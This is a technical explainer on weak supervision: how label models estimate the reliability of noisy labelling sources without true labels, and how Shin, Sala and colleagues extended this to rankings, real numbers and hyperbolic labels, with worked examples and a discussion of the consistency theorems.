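# Universalizing weak supervision: Frederic Sala and co-authors on combining noisy labels of any type

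## Estimating the reliability of noisy sources without true labels

Weak supervision produces training data for machine learning without labelling it by hand. A supervised model, such as a spam filter, learns from examples paired with correct answers, which people usually have to supply one at a time. Weak supervision replaces those answers with the outputs of several cheap, error-prone sources, such as short rules written as code, crowdworkers, database lookups, and models trained for other purposes. The sources contradict each other, and nobody knows in advance how good each one is. The central problem is to estimate how far to trust each source without correct answers to check it against.

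*Universalizing Weak Supervision* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to estimate, without true labels, the reliability of sources that give labels of any type, including rankings, numbers and trees. Changho Shin, Winfred Li, Harit Vishwakarma, Nicholas Roberts and Frederic Sala wrote it at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and it appeared at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2022. Sala, Shin's doctoral adviser, had spent the preceding years on narrower versions of the problem, mostly as a postdoc at Stanford. *Training Complex Models with Multi-Task Weak Supervision* (Ratner, Hancock and colleagues, 2018), which he co-wrote, recovered the accuracies of sources from how often they agree. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which he also co-wrote, reduced the calculation to a formula over three sources at a time.

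### The pipeline

Suppose a website wants a model that catches spam in its comment section. It has 50,000 comments and no labels.

The team starts by collecting sources, also called labeling functions, which take a comment and return a guess at its label. One might be a rule that marks every comment containing a link as spam, another a classifier left over from a different site, and another a crowdworker who skims the comments. Sources can be very small. In experiments by Ratner and colleagues, each task had 13 sources on average, and each source was about four lines of Python. Sources can also abstain, which Fu and colleagues illustrate with a search of TV news for interviews with Bernie Sanders. His name in the captions is a strong sign of an interview, but its absence means little, because nobody repeats it after the introduction. A source that checks for his name should therefore vote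 when it finds the name and abstain otherwise.

The team runs the sources over the comments to get a table of votes, with one row per comment and one column per source. It then fits a label model to these votes. This is a probability model of how each source's answer relates to the true label, which stays hidden throughout, and the fitted model gives an estimate of each source's reliability. The team uses these estimates to combine the votes on each comment into one label, the pseudolabel, often expressed as a probability ("92 percent spam"). Finally, it trains an ordinary supervised model, the end model, on the comments and their pseudolabels.

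The last step can improve on the pseudolabels because the end model takes the comment itself as input and can pick up wording that no rule mentions. In one of Fu and colleagues' tasks, finding commercials in TV footage, the sources relied on crude cues such as the black frames on either side of an ad, and a neural network trained on their combined output learned subtler visual features. The end model beat the label model in four of their seven tasks. In the other three, the label model came close or did slightly better because some sources used knowledge the end model could not easily learn, such as a face recogniser already trained on thousands of pictures of Sanders.

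How much hand-labelling this saves depends heavily on the task. In *Stronger Than You Think*, a later paper from Sala's group, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) counted how many correct labels an ordinary supervised model needs to catch up with models that also use weak labels. On four of six older benchmarks, it needed fewer than 200, which a person could produce in an afternoon. It needed more than 1,000 on two harder tasks, sorting banking queries into 77 intents and product reviews into 31 categories. Although the label model itself needs no correct labels, their pipeline used a small set of them to decide when to stop training, as is common.

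### Why equal votes fail

The obvious way to combine the sources is a majority vote, which needs no reliability estimates. It works well when the sources are about equally good but can fail badly when they are not. Shin and colleagues describe an extreme case in which one source is nearly always right and the others are close to random, so with equal weights the near-random votes outweigh the accurate one.

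Suppose nine sources vote on a yes-or-no label, and one is right 95 percent of the time while the other eight guess at random. The good source decides the majority only when the other eight split four against four, which happens 27 percent of the time. In the remaining 73 percent, the random guesses decide it. The majority is therefore right about 62 percent of the time, far less often than the good source alone.

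Real collections of sources are rarely this lopsided, and the measured benefit of learning the weights varies a lot. Ratner and colleagues gained 6.8 points of accuracy over a majority vote, averaged across three text classification tasks. Fu and colleagues found that learning the weights raised F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both misses and false alarms, from 58.0 to 91.9 on their interview task but only from 91.8 to 92.3 on commercials. Zhang and colleagues use majority vote as their default because earlier benchmarking had found it one of the most consistent methods across tasks. A learned label model is therefore not always worth using over a majority vote, and it is most likely to help where the sources differ in quality.

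### How agreement reveals accuracy

The true label y of a comment is +1 for spam and −1 for a genuine comment, and λa is the vote of source a, coded the same way. The product λa·y is +1 when the source is right and −1 when it is wrong, so its average over all comments, E[λa·y], measures accuracy on a scale from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (right half the time) to 1 (always right). A source with an error rate of 0.1 has accuracy 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

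Nobody can compute this average directly, because y is hidden, but the team can compute the average product of two sources' votes, E[λa·λb], which is high when the sources usually agree. Since y is either +1 or −1, y² is always 1, so λa·λb equals (λa·y)·(λb·y). This means that whether two sources agree depends only on whether each is right.

The next step needs an assumption, conditional independence: once the true label is fixed, one source's error tells nothing about another's. Two rules that both search for links would break it, since the same harmless link would fool both. If it holds, and if each source errs equally often on spam and on genuine comments, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

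E[λa·λb] = E[λa·y] · E[λb·y]

The left side comes from the table of votes, and the right side is the product of two unknown accuracies. One such equation can't determine both accuracies, because an average product of 0.48 fits 0.8 and 0.6 as well as it fits 0.96 and 0.5. Adding a third source fixes this by giving three pairs, and so three equations in three unknowns.

Suppose the old classifier is wrong on 10 percent of comments, the crowdworker on 20 percent and the link rule on 30 percent. Their accuracies are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The team does not know these numbers and sees only the following.

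| Pair of sources | Share of comments on which they agree | Average product of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier and crowdworker | 74% | 0.48 |
| Classifier and link rule | 66% | 0.32 |
| Crowdworker and link rule | 62% | 0.24 |

Multiply the two averages that involve the classifier, 0.48 and 0.32. The result contains the classifier's accuracy twice and each of the other two accuracies once. Dividing by 0.24, the product of those other two, leaves the classifier's accuracy squared:

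√(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = √0.64 = 0.8

The same manipulation gives √(0.48 × 0.24 / 0.32) = 0.6 for the crowdworker and √(0.32 × 0.24 / 0.48) = 0.4 for the link rule. This procedure is called the triplet method. Fu and colleagues credit the idea to Joglekar and co-authors, who applied an equivalent scheme to crowdworkers in 2013, and to Chaganty and Liang, who used groups of three for a broader class of models in 2014. Fu's team extended it to sources that abstain and added an analysis of the end model. On tasks with a simple structure, their version estimated the parameters 170 times faster on average than earlier weak supervision software, which had to approach the answer by repeated small adjustments.

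The square root leaves the sign of the accuracies undetermined. Accuracies of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4, meaning sources that are wrong on 90, 80 and 70 percent of comments, produce the same table as 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and more unlabelled comments would not help. The table does show which sources share a sign, since two sources with a positive average product must both be better than chance or both be worse. The only remaining choice is whether to flip every sign at once. Label models resolve this with the assumption that the sources beat chance on average. Fu and colleagues compare the two solutions and keep the one whose accuracies add up to a positive number.

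This method tolerates an occasional bad source. If the link rule had accuracy −0.4, the candidates would be (0.8, 0.6, −0.4) and its mirror image, with sums of 1.0 and −1.0, and the method would still choose correctly. Ratner and colleagues require the sources to be non-adversarial on average. If they aren't, for example because someone swapped the two labels in most of the rules, the method picks the wrong candidate and reverses the pseudolabels.

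The product rule requires symmetric errors but not balanced classes. Suppose half of the comments are spam, and three sources recognise all of it but guess at random on genuine comments. Each source has accuracy 0.5, so the rule predicts an average product of 0.25. The actual average is 0.5 because the sources always agree on spam, so the formula overestimates their accuracy as 0.71. For such cases, Fu and colleagues give a longer version that tracks each source's behaviour on each class separately, assumes the share of each class is known, and solves a quadratic equation.

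The method also needs every source in a triplet to carry some signal. If the eight coin flippers were perfectly random, all the average products would be zero and the formula would divide zero by zero. Nearly random sources cause a milder version of this problem. Two sources that are each right 55 percent of the time have an average product of 0.01, and with 10,000 comments the sampling error is also about 0.01. Fu and colleagues therefore compute each accuracy from every available triplet and take the mean or median. When they used randomly chosen single triplets instead, performance dropped by 23.8 points on average.

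Once the accuracies are known, the votes can carry different weights. Suppose the classifier labels a comment as spam, while the crowdworker and the link rule both label it as genuine. A majority vote would label it as genuine. If half of all comments are spam, the classifier's vote favours spam by 9 to 1 (0.9 against 0.1), while the crowdworker's favours genuine by 4 to 1 and the link rule's by 7 to 3, which combine to 9.3 to 1. The probability of spam is therefore 49 percent. The pseudolabel should record this uncertainty, which an end model trained on probabilities can use.

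### One label type at a time

This approach requires labels that are +1 or −1. It can relate the sources' unknown accuracies to their observed agreement because the true label y satisfies y² = 1, but a label such as an ordering of five films can't be squared. Before 2022, researchers therefore built a new label model for each new type of label.

Each extension to a new kind of label took a new model and a new algorithm. Ratner and colleagues covered sets of related classes, where one source might separate people from organisations and another doctors from lawyers. Their algorithm relied on the inverse covariance matrix of the votes, which shows how each pair of sources varies together once the influence of the others is removed, having zeros for pairs with no direct dependence. Shin and colleagues remark that it is unclear how to carry such a property over to permutations or curved spaces.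 Sala, Varma and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Resolution Weak Supervision for Sequential Data*, built a label model for video and other sequences, in which some sources label a single frame and others a whole scene. Safranchik and co-authors published another label model for sequences in 2020. In 2021 Hooper and co-authors, including Sala, handled segmentation masks, which mark the pixels of an image that belong to an object.

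One shortcut is to treat every possible answer as its own class. Five films can be ordered in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways, so ranking them becomes a classification problem with 120 classes, which existing software can accept. Shin and colleagues included this approach among their baselines, using Snorkel, a weak supervision system from Stanford.

Treating each possible label as a separate class discards most of the information in the sources' answers. Suppose the true order of five films is A, B, C, D, E. A source that answers B, A, C, D, E has one of the ten pairs of films in the wrong order, while a source that answers E, D, C, B, A has all ten wrong. If each ranking is a class, both answers count as equally wrong. The effect on agreement rates is worse, because the label model has no other information to use. Two good sources that each make one small mistake, in different places, count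 as disagreeing, just as two random sources would. The shortcut fails completely for numerical labels, because two sources that give a film similar ratings, such as 7.1 and 7.2, almost never match exactly, and there is no finite list of classes for the ratings.

The shortcut doesn't account for near agreement. Shin and colleagues accounted for it by measuring the distance between two sources' answers instead of checking whether the answers match exactly.

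## One label model for rankings, numbers and other label types

The method of Shin and colleagues works for any labels that form a metric space, which is a set of possible labels with a distance d between any two of them. For two ratings, the distance can be the gap between the numbers. For two rankings, it can be the Kendall tau distance, the number of item pairs that the rankings put in opposite order. The label model then gives the probability of the sources' answers when the true label is y:

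p(λ1, …, λm | y) = (1/Z) · exp(−Σ θa·d(λa, y) − Σ θab·d(λa, λb))

The first sum covers all m sources, and λa is the answer of source a. Each extra unit of distance between a source's answer and the true label multiplies the probability of that answer by exp(−θa), so the accuracy parameter θa determines how quickly the probability of an error falls as the error grows. At θa = 0, the source's answer does not depend on the true label.

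The second sum covers only the pairs of sources that the user lists as correlated, such as two rules that both search for links. A positive θab makes the two answers more likely to be close together, whether or not they are right. If the list is empty, the second sum disappears and the sources are conditionally independent. The constant Z makes the probabilities of all possible answers add to 1.

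### What the model becomes for each label type

For binary labels, the distance is 0 if two labels match and 1 if they don't. A right answer is then exp(θa) times as likely as a wrong one, so θa is the logarithm of the source's odds of being right. The old spam classifier is right on 90 percent of comments, so its odds are 9 to 1 and θa = ln 9 ≈ 2.20.

With the Kendall tau distance, the model for a single source is the Mallows model, a standard distribution over rankings that dates from 1957. If the true order of three films is 123 and a source has θ = 1, the source returns 123 with probability 49 percent. The rankings 213 and 132 reverse one pair and have probability 18 percent each. The rankings 231 and 312 reverse two pairs and have probability 7 percent each, and the complete reversal, 321, has probability 2 percent.

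Statisticians usually fit a Mallows model to many rankings scattered around one true ranking. Shin and colleagues point out that the fitting is harder in weak supervision. Each set of films has its own true ranking, so nobody can simply pool a source's rankings across sets to see how widely they scatter. The rankings of a single set share a true ranking, but they come from sources with different values of θ.

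For real numbers, Shin and colleagues use the squared difference as d. This is not strictly a distance, but they allow d to be a distance raised to a power. The model then describes sources with Gaussian (bell-curve) errors. If the label is a vector of k numbers, the source's mean squared error is k/(2θ), as Guha, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Smoothie*. A source of single-number ratings with θ = 0.5 therefore has a mean squared error of 1.

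The model also covers hyperbolic space, a curved space in which the volume within a given distance of a point grows exponentially with that distance. The number of nodes in a branching tree also grows exponentially with depth, so hyperbolic space suits labels that mark a position in a hierarchy. Van Spengler and Mettes (2025), in *Low-distortion and GPU-compatible Tree Embeddings in Hyperbolic Space*, describe it as vastly better than flat space for representing trees. The distance between two points is the length of the shortest path between them, and using its square in the model gives a curved-space version of Gaussian errors.

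A single θ per source assumes that the source is equally accurate on every part of the label. Shin and colleagues also allow a separate weight for each coordinate of a vector, or a matrix of weights, so that a source can be more accurate in some directions than in others.

### Majority vote for any label type

If all sources are conditionally independent and equally accurate, the best guess is the label with the smallest total distance to their answers, and nothing needs to be estimated. Shin and colleagues treat this rule as the generalization of a majority vote, and for several label types it already had a name.

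| Label type | Distance | Generalized majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 0 if equal, 1 if not | Majority vote |
| Rankings | Kendall tau | Kemeny rule |
| Real numbers | Squared difference | Mean |
| Points in hyperbolic space | Squared length of the shortest path | Fréchet mean |

The choice of distance determines the rule for combining labels. Suppose three sources rate a film 4, 5 and 9. The sum of squared differences is smallest at the mean, 6, where it equals 4 + 1 + 9 = 14. The sum of absolute differences is smallest at the median, 5, which the outlying 9 influences much less.

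The Fréchet mean extends the ordinary mean to any space with distances. Maurice Fréchet proposed it in 1948, according to *Statistical models and probabilistic methods on Riemannian manifolds* (2021), which also shows that a set of points can have more than one. For example, two opposite points on a circle have two Fréchet means, one at the midpoint of each arc between them. In hyperbolic space, any finite set of points has exactly one.

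### Estimating the weights

To estimate unequal accuracies, the user must supply three things:

- the distance between labels
- the prior, meaning how common each true label is or, for numbers, how widely the true values vary
- the list of correlated pairs of sources

Shin and colleagues assume that the user knows the prior, and they cite existing techniques for estimating it. Each source must also belong to a group of three in which no two are listed as correlated.

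Rankings can't be multiplied together, so the algorithm first maps each label to a vector, which can be multiplied by another vector coordinate by coordinate. This map is called an embedding. It produces either vectors in which each entry is either +1 or −1, or vectors of real numbers.

Rankings have a natural embedding as vectors of ±1s, with one coordinate for each pair of items. For three films, the coordinates record whether film 1 comes before 2, 1 before 3, and 2 before 3. The ranking 123 becomes (+,+,+) and 312 becomes (+,−,−). Their inner product, found by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results, is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The inner product always equals the number of pairs minus twice the Kendall tau distance. Here −1 = 3 − 2×2, so the distance is 2. In Snorkel AI's *Weak supervision for non-categorical applications + superalignment* (2024), Shin gets the same distance by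 counting the swaps of neighbours that turn 312 into 132 and then 123.

For labels without such a natural embedding, the default is multidimensional scaling, which takes a table of distances and looks for points whose straight-line distances match it. *Lifting Weak Supervision To Structured Prediction* (Vishwakarma, Roberts and Sala, 2022) points out that an exact match does not always exist. When it doesn't, the mismatch adds an error to the estimates.

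The algorithm next averages the products of the sources' answers, one coordinate at a time, and solves for the accuracies with the triplet method. In the ranking example, the first coordinate holds each source's vote on whether film 1 beats film 2, which is a binary label. For these binary labels, the algorithm uses the quadratic version of the triplet method, which does not require symmetric errors. This version takes the prior, how often each source gives +1, and how often both sources in each pair give +1, and it returns the probability that a source gives +1 for a particular true label.

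For vectors of real numbers, the solution is a simple formula. Write E for an average over all data points, and let λa and y stand for one coordinate of the embedded answer and the embedded true label. Up to its sign,

E[λa·y] = √(E[λa·λb] · E[λa·λc] · E[y²] / E[λb·λc])

This is the formula from the spam example with an extra factor, E[y²], which is always 1 for binary labels and here comes from the prior. As before, the sign follows from the assumption that the sources are better than random on average.

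Suppose the true values average 0 with variance 4, and three sources, a, b and c, add independent errors that average 0 with variances 1, 4 and 9. The errors average out when the answers of any two sources are multiplied, so each average product is 4, and the formula gives E[λa·y] = √(4 × 4 × 4 / 4) = 4. The mean squared error of source a is E[λa²] − 2·E[λa·y] + E[y²]. The average square of its answers is 4 + 1 = 5, so its mean squared error is 5 − 8 + 4 = 1, which matches the variance of its errors.

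The remaining step converts each source's average distance from the truth into θ. For Gaussian errors, θ = k/(2 × mean squared error). For rankings, the algorithm adds up the estimated probabilities that the source puts each pair in the wrong order, which gives the source's expected Kendall tau distance from the truth. It then finds the θ at which a Mallows model has that expected distance.

This search is easy because the constant Z of a Mallows model has a closed form, given in *Partition-Mallows Model and Its Inference for Rank Aggregation* (2021). For three items, Z equals (1 + q)(1 + q + q²), where q = exp(−θ). This gives an expected distance of 1.5 at θ = 0, 0.69 at θ = 1 and 0.27 at θ = 2. The expected distance falls steadily as θ rises, so a computer can quickly find the θ that matches a given distance.

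### The isotropic Gaussian shortcut

Shin and colleagues also describe a much shorter calculation for errors that are Gaussian and isotropic, meaning equally large in every direction. This calculation needs neither the prior nor an embedding.

Write the error of source a as λa − y. The difference between two answers, λa − λb, is the difference between the two errors, because y cancels. Squaring it gives the square of each error minus twice their product. If the errors are independent and average zero, the product averages zero as well. The mean squared distance between two sources, Dab, is therefore the sum of their mean squared errors:

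Dab = E d²(λa, y) + E d²(λb, y)

Three sources give three such equations. Adding the two that involve source a and subtracting the third leaves twice the mean squared error of a:

E d²(λa, y) = ½(Dab + Dac − Dbc)

If the true mean squared errors are 1, 4 and 9, the observed distances between the sources are 1 + 4 = 5, 1 + 9 = 10 and 4 + 9 = 13. The formula gives ½(5 + 10 − 13) = 1 for the first source, and likewise 4 for the second and 9 for the third. With more than three sources, Guha and colleagues average each source's estimates of θ over every possible pair of partners.

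The shortcut is only approximate for rankings. It can use Kendall tau distances directly, since these are a quarter of the squared distances between the ±1 vectors. But errors in ±1 vectors do not average to zero. When the true label is +1, the only possible error is −1, so two wrong sources err in the same direction and end up closer together than the formula implies.

In the spam example, the classifier and the crowdworker disagree on 26 percent of comments, the classifier and the link rule on 34 percent, and the crowdworker and the link rule on 38 percent. From these figures, the shortcut estimates error rates of 11 percent for the classifier, 15 percent for the crowdworker and 23 percent for the link rule. The true rates are 10, 20 and 30 percent. The order is right, but the shortcut underestimates the error rates of the two weaker sources and would give them too much weight. The same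 bias affects each pair of items in a ranking. Shin and colleagues still used the shortcut in their main ranking experiments, and they write that it performs well in practice.

### Choosing the pseudolabel

The pseudolabel is the label z with the smallest weighted total distance to the sources' answers:

ŷ = argmin over z of Σ θa·d(λa, z)

This is the generalized majority vote with each source's distance multiplied by its θ. For binary labels, it is a weighted majority vote. In the earlier case where only the old classifier voted for spam, the classifier has a weight of 2.20 and the other two sources have a combined weight of 2.23, so the pseudolabel is "genuine". This matches the 49 percent probability of spam calculated for that case.

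The weights can reverse the result for rankings too. Suppose a source with weight 3 gives the ranking 123 and two sources, each with weight 1, give 321. The two rankings are 3 apart.

| Candidate | Total distance, equal votes | Total distance, weighted votes |
|---|---|---|
| 123 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 1×3 + 1×3 = 6 |
| 321 | 3 | 3×3 = 9 |

Equal votes choose 321, and weighted votes choose 123. None of the other four rankings does better in either case.

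For numbers, the rule gives a weighted average. Sources with mean squared errors of 1, 4 and 9 get weights in the proportions 1, 1/4 and 1/9, and their weighted average has a mean squared error of 0.73. The plain mean has a mean squared error of 1.56, which is worse than the best source alone.

The rule has no terms for correlated sources because the distance between two answers does not depend on z. Correlations affect the result only through the estimated θ values. For single numbers, Shin and colleagues give another formula that skips θ and computes the expected true value directly from the covariances, which measure how the sources vary with each other and with the truth.

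### When the rule is exact

Shin and colleagues call this rule the maximum-likelihood estimator, meaning that it picks the label that would make the observed answers most probable. The rule leaves out the constant Z, so the name is correct only if Z is the same for every possible true label.

Z is the same for every ranking. Renaming the items does not change the Kendall tau distance, so every ranking has the same number of others at each distance, as Vitelli, Sørensen and colleagues (2014) explain in *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model*. Z is also the same for every point in ordinary flat space, because the space looks the same from every point. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026) prove the corresponding result for a family of curved spaces that includes hyperbolic space in *Mixture of Geodesic Factor Analyzers on Riemannian Homogeneous Spaces*.

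When the labels are nodes of an arbitrary graph and the distance is the number of steps between them, the rule can pick the wrong label. For example, suppose a hub has ten outer nodes, each linked only to the hub, and there are three independent sources with θ = 1. If the true label is the hub, each source returns it 21 percent of the time, because ten wrong answers are one step away. If the true label is an outer node, each source returns it 39 percent of the time and the hub 14 percent.

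Suppose two sources return the hub and one returns an outer node. The rule picks the hub because its total distance from the three answers is 1, while the outer node's is 2. But these answers are 2.2 times as likely if the true label is that outer node as they are if it is the hub. Adding the logarithm of Z for each candidate label to that label's total distance would correct this.

### Computing the answer

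Finding the best ranking can be hard because pairwise majorities can contradict each other. If three equally weighted sources give the rankings 123, 231 and 312, a majority ranks 1 before 2, 2 before 3, and 3 before 1, which no single ranking can satisfy. Finding the Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the number of items.

Finding the Kemeny ranking is NP-hard even with three sources. Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, settled this 25-year-old question with a proof found by the AI model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, proved the result independently and extended it to maximum-likelihood rankings in the Mallows model. Madarasi also describes the problem as easy when more than two thirds of the rankings agree on the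 order of each pair, because the majority orders then contain no cycles and together give the Kemeny ranking.

For short rankings, the hardness has no practical effect. A computer can check all 120 orders of five items, the length Shin and colleagues typically used. Ten items have 3.6 million orders, and twenty have more than 10¹⁸. For long rankings, Shin and colleagues suggest known approximation algorithms.

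The same rule handles labels that combine several types, such as a class and a confidence score. Shin and colleagues treat the combination as a single label in a product space, where the squared distance is the sum of the squared distances for each part. Each source has a separate θ for each part, so its confidence scores can be much less reliable than its classes. The user may have to rescale the distances so that one part does not dominate the sum. A source that returns only one part can abstain on the rest.

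## What the theorems guarantee and which assumptions they need

An estimator is consistent if its error goes to zero as the amount of data grows. Shin and colleagues proved consistency for two versions of their method, one for labels embedded as vectors of ±1s and one for numerical labels. Both proofs concern the estimated reliability of the sources. The pseudolabels can still be wrong when those estimates are exact, because even perfect weights average out only part of the sources' errors, and more unlabelled data cannot remove the rest.

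### How quickly the error shrinks

Theorem 4.1 covers vectors of ±1s, and therefore rankings. It concerns the probability that a source gives +1 for a particular true label. With probability at least 1 − δ, the quadratic version of the triplet method recovers this number in all d coordinates at once, with an error of order

(ln(2d²/δ) / 2n)^(1/4)

where n is the number of data points. The number of coordinates matters little because it appears inside a logarithm. Going from 5 films (10 pairs) to 20 films (190 pairs) raises the bound by about 14 percent at δ = 0.05.

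Theorem 4.2 covers single numbers. The error in E[λa·y] is of order n^(−1/2), the usual rate for an average.

Halving an error of order n^(−1/2), where n is the number of data points, takes 4 times as much data, while halving one of order n^(−1/4) takes 16 times as much.

The slower rate comes from the quadratic formula. Its inputs are frequencies, such as how often two sources both give +1, and their sampling errors are of order n^(−1/2). The formula takes a square root, which magnifies errors near zero. If the true value under the root is 0, an error of 0.0001 becomes 0.01. In the proof, this turns n^(−1/2) into n^(−1/4). The effect disappears far from zero, since √0.6401 differs from √0.64 by only 0.00006. The rate in Theorem 4.1 is therefore a worst case, and the error can shrink faster when the sources carry a clear signal.

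The bound in Theorem 4.2 is also pessimistic. It contains the factor a^(−10) + a^(−6), where a is the smallest absolute value of E[λ·y] among the sources. When a is small, halving it multiplies the bound by about a thousand. The formula itself is much less sensitive, since its error roughly doubles if all three values halve and the sampling errors are small. The theorem therefore establishes the rate but is little help in deciding how much data to collect.

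### What Theorem 4.1 assumes

Theorem 4.1 needs five assumptions:

- The user knows how common each true label is.
- There are only two possible true labels.
- The user can recover the signs, for example because the sources beat chance on average.
- At least three sources are conditionally independent.
- The embedding is isometric, meaning that it preserves every distance.

For rankings, the most restrictive assumption is that only two true labels are possible. The sources may return any of the 120 orders of five films, but the true order must always be one of the same two. This limit comes from counting equations and unknowns. In each coordinate, three sources and two possible true labels give six unknown probabilities. The data give six equations: three from how often each source gives +1, and three from how often each pair of sources both give +1. A third possible true label would raise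 the number of unknowns to nine without adding an equation.

Treating each pair of films as a separate yes-or-no question doesn't solve this. Suppose a source ranks three films following a Mallows model with θ = 1. It orders films 1 and 2 correctly 73 percent of the time if they are neighbours in the true order, and 84 percent of the time if the third film comes between them. Neighbouring films are harder for every source, so the sources tend to make mistakes on the same pairs. Their errors are therefore not independent given only that film 1 belongs before film 2.

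A corollary extends the result from these probabilities to θ itself, but only if all three sources have θ above 4 ln 2, or about 2.77. A source at that threshold returns the exact order of five films 78 percent of the time. The simulated sources in the main ranking experiments were far worse, with θ between 0.2 and 1 for a third of them and between 0.001 and 0.01 for the rest. Even at θ = 1, a source gets the exact order only 20 percent of the time. In an additional synthetic test, 8 of the 18 sources had θ between 2 and 5.

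The threshold comes from a step in the proof and is probably stricter than necessary. The method finds θ by matching a source's expected distance from the truth. As θ rises, this expected distance always falls, at a rate equal to the variance of the distance, so there is always exactly one match. Very large values of θ are harder to estimate precisely. For three films, the expected distance falls by 0.43 between θ = 1 and θ = 2 but by only 0.02 between θ = 4 and θ = 5, so when θ is large, a small error in the distance becomes a large error in θ.

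### When the embedding distorts distances

Some sets of labels have no isometric embedding in Euclidean space. One example is a hub with three outer nodes, each one step from the hub and two steps from the others. To match these distances, the hub would have to be the midpoint of all three pairs of outer nodes, which is impossible. The best embedding that never stretches a distance puts the outer nodes 1.73 apart instead of 2.

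Theorem 4.3 bounds the resulting error. Scale the embedding so that it never stretches a distance, and let ε be the largest fraction by which it shrinks one, here 0.13. Then

‖θ − θ′‖ ≤ ε‖μ‖ / e_min

θ is the list of true parameters, and θ′ is the list a consistent estimator would get from the embedded distances. The vector μ contains the average distances in the label model, both from each source to the truth and between correlated sources. e_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of these distances over all allowed parameter values. It is small if some distance hardly varies.

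An isometric embedding has ε = 0 and adds no error. With any other embedding, some error can remain no matter how much data the user collects. The bound is loosest when the sources differ widely in quality, because the worst source contributes most to ‖μ‖ while a nearly perfect source makes e_min small.

### Errors that more data cannot remove

The theorems do not cover the isotropic shortcut for rankings. Its bias is easy to calculate for binary labels, although the paper by Shin and colleagues does not include the calculation. Two independent sources with error rates pa and pb disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of pa + pb − 2·pa·pb. The shortcut ignores the last term. With unlimited data, its estimate for source a is

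pa + pb·pc − pa·(pb + pc)

In the spam example, this gives the earlier estimates of 11, 15 and 23 percent instead of the true 10, 20 and 30 percent, and adding more comments would never correct the estimates.

The estimates still rank the sources correctly, because the estimated gap between a and b is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2pc, which is positive if source c beats chance. But this factor also shrinks the gaps, which makes the weights too equal. In the earlier case where only the classifier voted for spam, weights based on these estimates would give a 30 percent probability of spam instead of 49 percent. The bias nearly disappears when the sources are accurate. For example, true error rates of 1, 2 and 3 percent give estimates of 1.01, 1.95 and 2.93 percent.

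A second calculation, also not from the paper, shows the effect of an error that all sources share. Suppose three sources have independent errors with variances 1, 4 and 9, and each source also adds 10 to every answer. The best source's mean squared error is then 10² + 1 = 101. The shortcut still estimates this error as 1, because the shared offset cancels when one answer is subtracted from another and so doesn't change the distances between the sources' answers.

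The full formula does somewhat better because it also uses the prior. If the true values average 0 with variance 4, it gives about 68 for the same source, still well below 101. The relative weights from the shortcut remain correct because every source has the same offset. But the pseudolabels are about 10 too high, and an end model trained on them would reproduce the offset.

### A repair for finite sets of labels

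Three of the paper's five authors returned to these problems later in 2022. Vishwakarma and colleagues wrote that the earlier method guaranteed consistency only in "highly restrictive settings", citing the isometric embedding and the limit of two true labels. They added that the earlier paper did not explain how to find isometric embeddings in general, or analyse how well an end model trained on the pseudolabels would perform.

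They solve the embedding problem with a pseudo-Euclidean space, where the squared distance between two points is the ordinary squared distance in some coordinates minus the ordinary squared distance in the rest. Any finite metric space has an exact embedding in such a space.

The hub and its three outer nodes need two positive coordinates and one negative coordinate. The positive coordinates place the outer nodes at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2, and the hub at its centre. The squared distance from the hub to each corner is then 4/3, which is 1/3 too large. The negative coordinate is 0 for the hub and 1/√3 for every outer node, which subtracts the extra 1/3. The outer nodes have the same negative coordinate, so they stay 2 apart. Three coordinates are still enough if each branch is a chain of 100 nodes, whereas giving each node its own coordinate would take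 301.

To allow more than two true labels, Vishwakarma and colleagues use products of three sources' answers instead of two. They multiply each coordinate of source a's answer by each coordinate of b's and c's, and average over the data. The result is a three-dimensional table of numbers, or tensor. If the sources are conditionally independent, the tensor is a weighted sum with one term for each possible true label:

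T = Σ wy · μa,y ⊗ μb,y ⊗ μc,y

Here wy is the probability of true label y, μa,y is the average answer of source a when the true label is y, and ⊗ means multiplying every coordinate of one vector by every coordinate of the next. An existing algorithm splits the tensor into these terms, which gives both the average answers and the probabilities of the true labels, so the estimator does not need those probabilities in advance. The average answers then give each source's mean squared distance from the truth, which in turn gives its θ.

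The error bound is largely an application of earlier work by Anandkumar, Ge and Janzamin (2014), in *Sample Complexity Analysis for Learning Overcomplete Latent Variable Models through Tensor Methods*. Let k be the number of possible true labels and d the number of coordinates. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the error in the high-noise case is of order

k·√(d/n) + √k/d

The positive and negative coordinates each contribute an error of this form. The first term vanishes as n grows, but the second does not depend on n, which is why the paper calls the estimator nearly consistent. Using more coordinates reduces the second term but increases the first.

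The proof also needs new assumptions. There must be at least k positive and k negative coordinates, and the average answers must have length 1 in each part. Each average answer must also be at an angle of less than 90 degrees to the true label, so that the algorithm can recover the signs. The three sources must still be conditionally independent.

The requirement on coordinates excludes some simple cases. The three-branched tree has only one negative coordinate, so it meets this requirement only if the true label never changes. Vishwakarma and colleagues say the assumptions about dimensions, lengths and signs could be relaxed with a more complicated analysis.

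### Pythagoras in hyperbolic space

Hyperbolic space contains infinitely many points, so the tensor method does not apply. Vishwakarma and colleagues instead adapt the version of Pythagoras' theorem behind the isotropic shortcut. In flat space, independent errors are at right angles on average, so their mean squares add. Hyperbolic space has a corresponding rule that uses the function cosh x = (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/2.

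The true label and two answers form a triangle. If α is its angle at the true label, the hyperbolic law of cosines gives

cosh d(λa, λb) = cosh d(λa, y) · cosh d(λb, y) − sinh d(λa, y) · sinh d(λb, y) · cos α

where sinh x = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go in opposite directions, the last term averages zero. Hyperbolic space also looks the same from every point, so the typical size of an error does not depend on y. The average of the remaining product is therefore the product of the averages. Writing Aa for E cosh d(λa, y) and Cab for E cosh d(λa, λb),

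Cab = Aa · Ab

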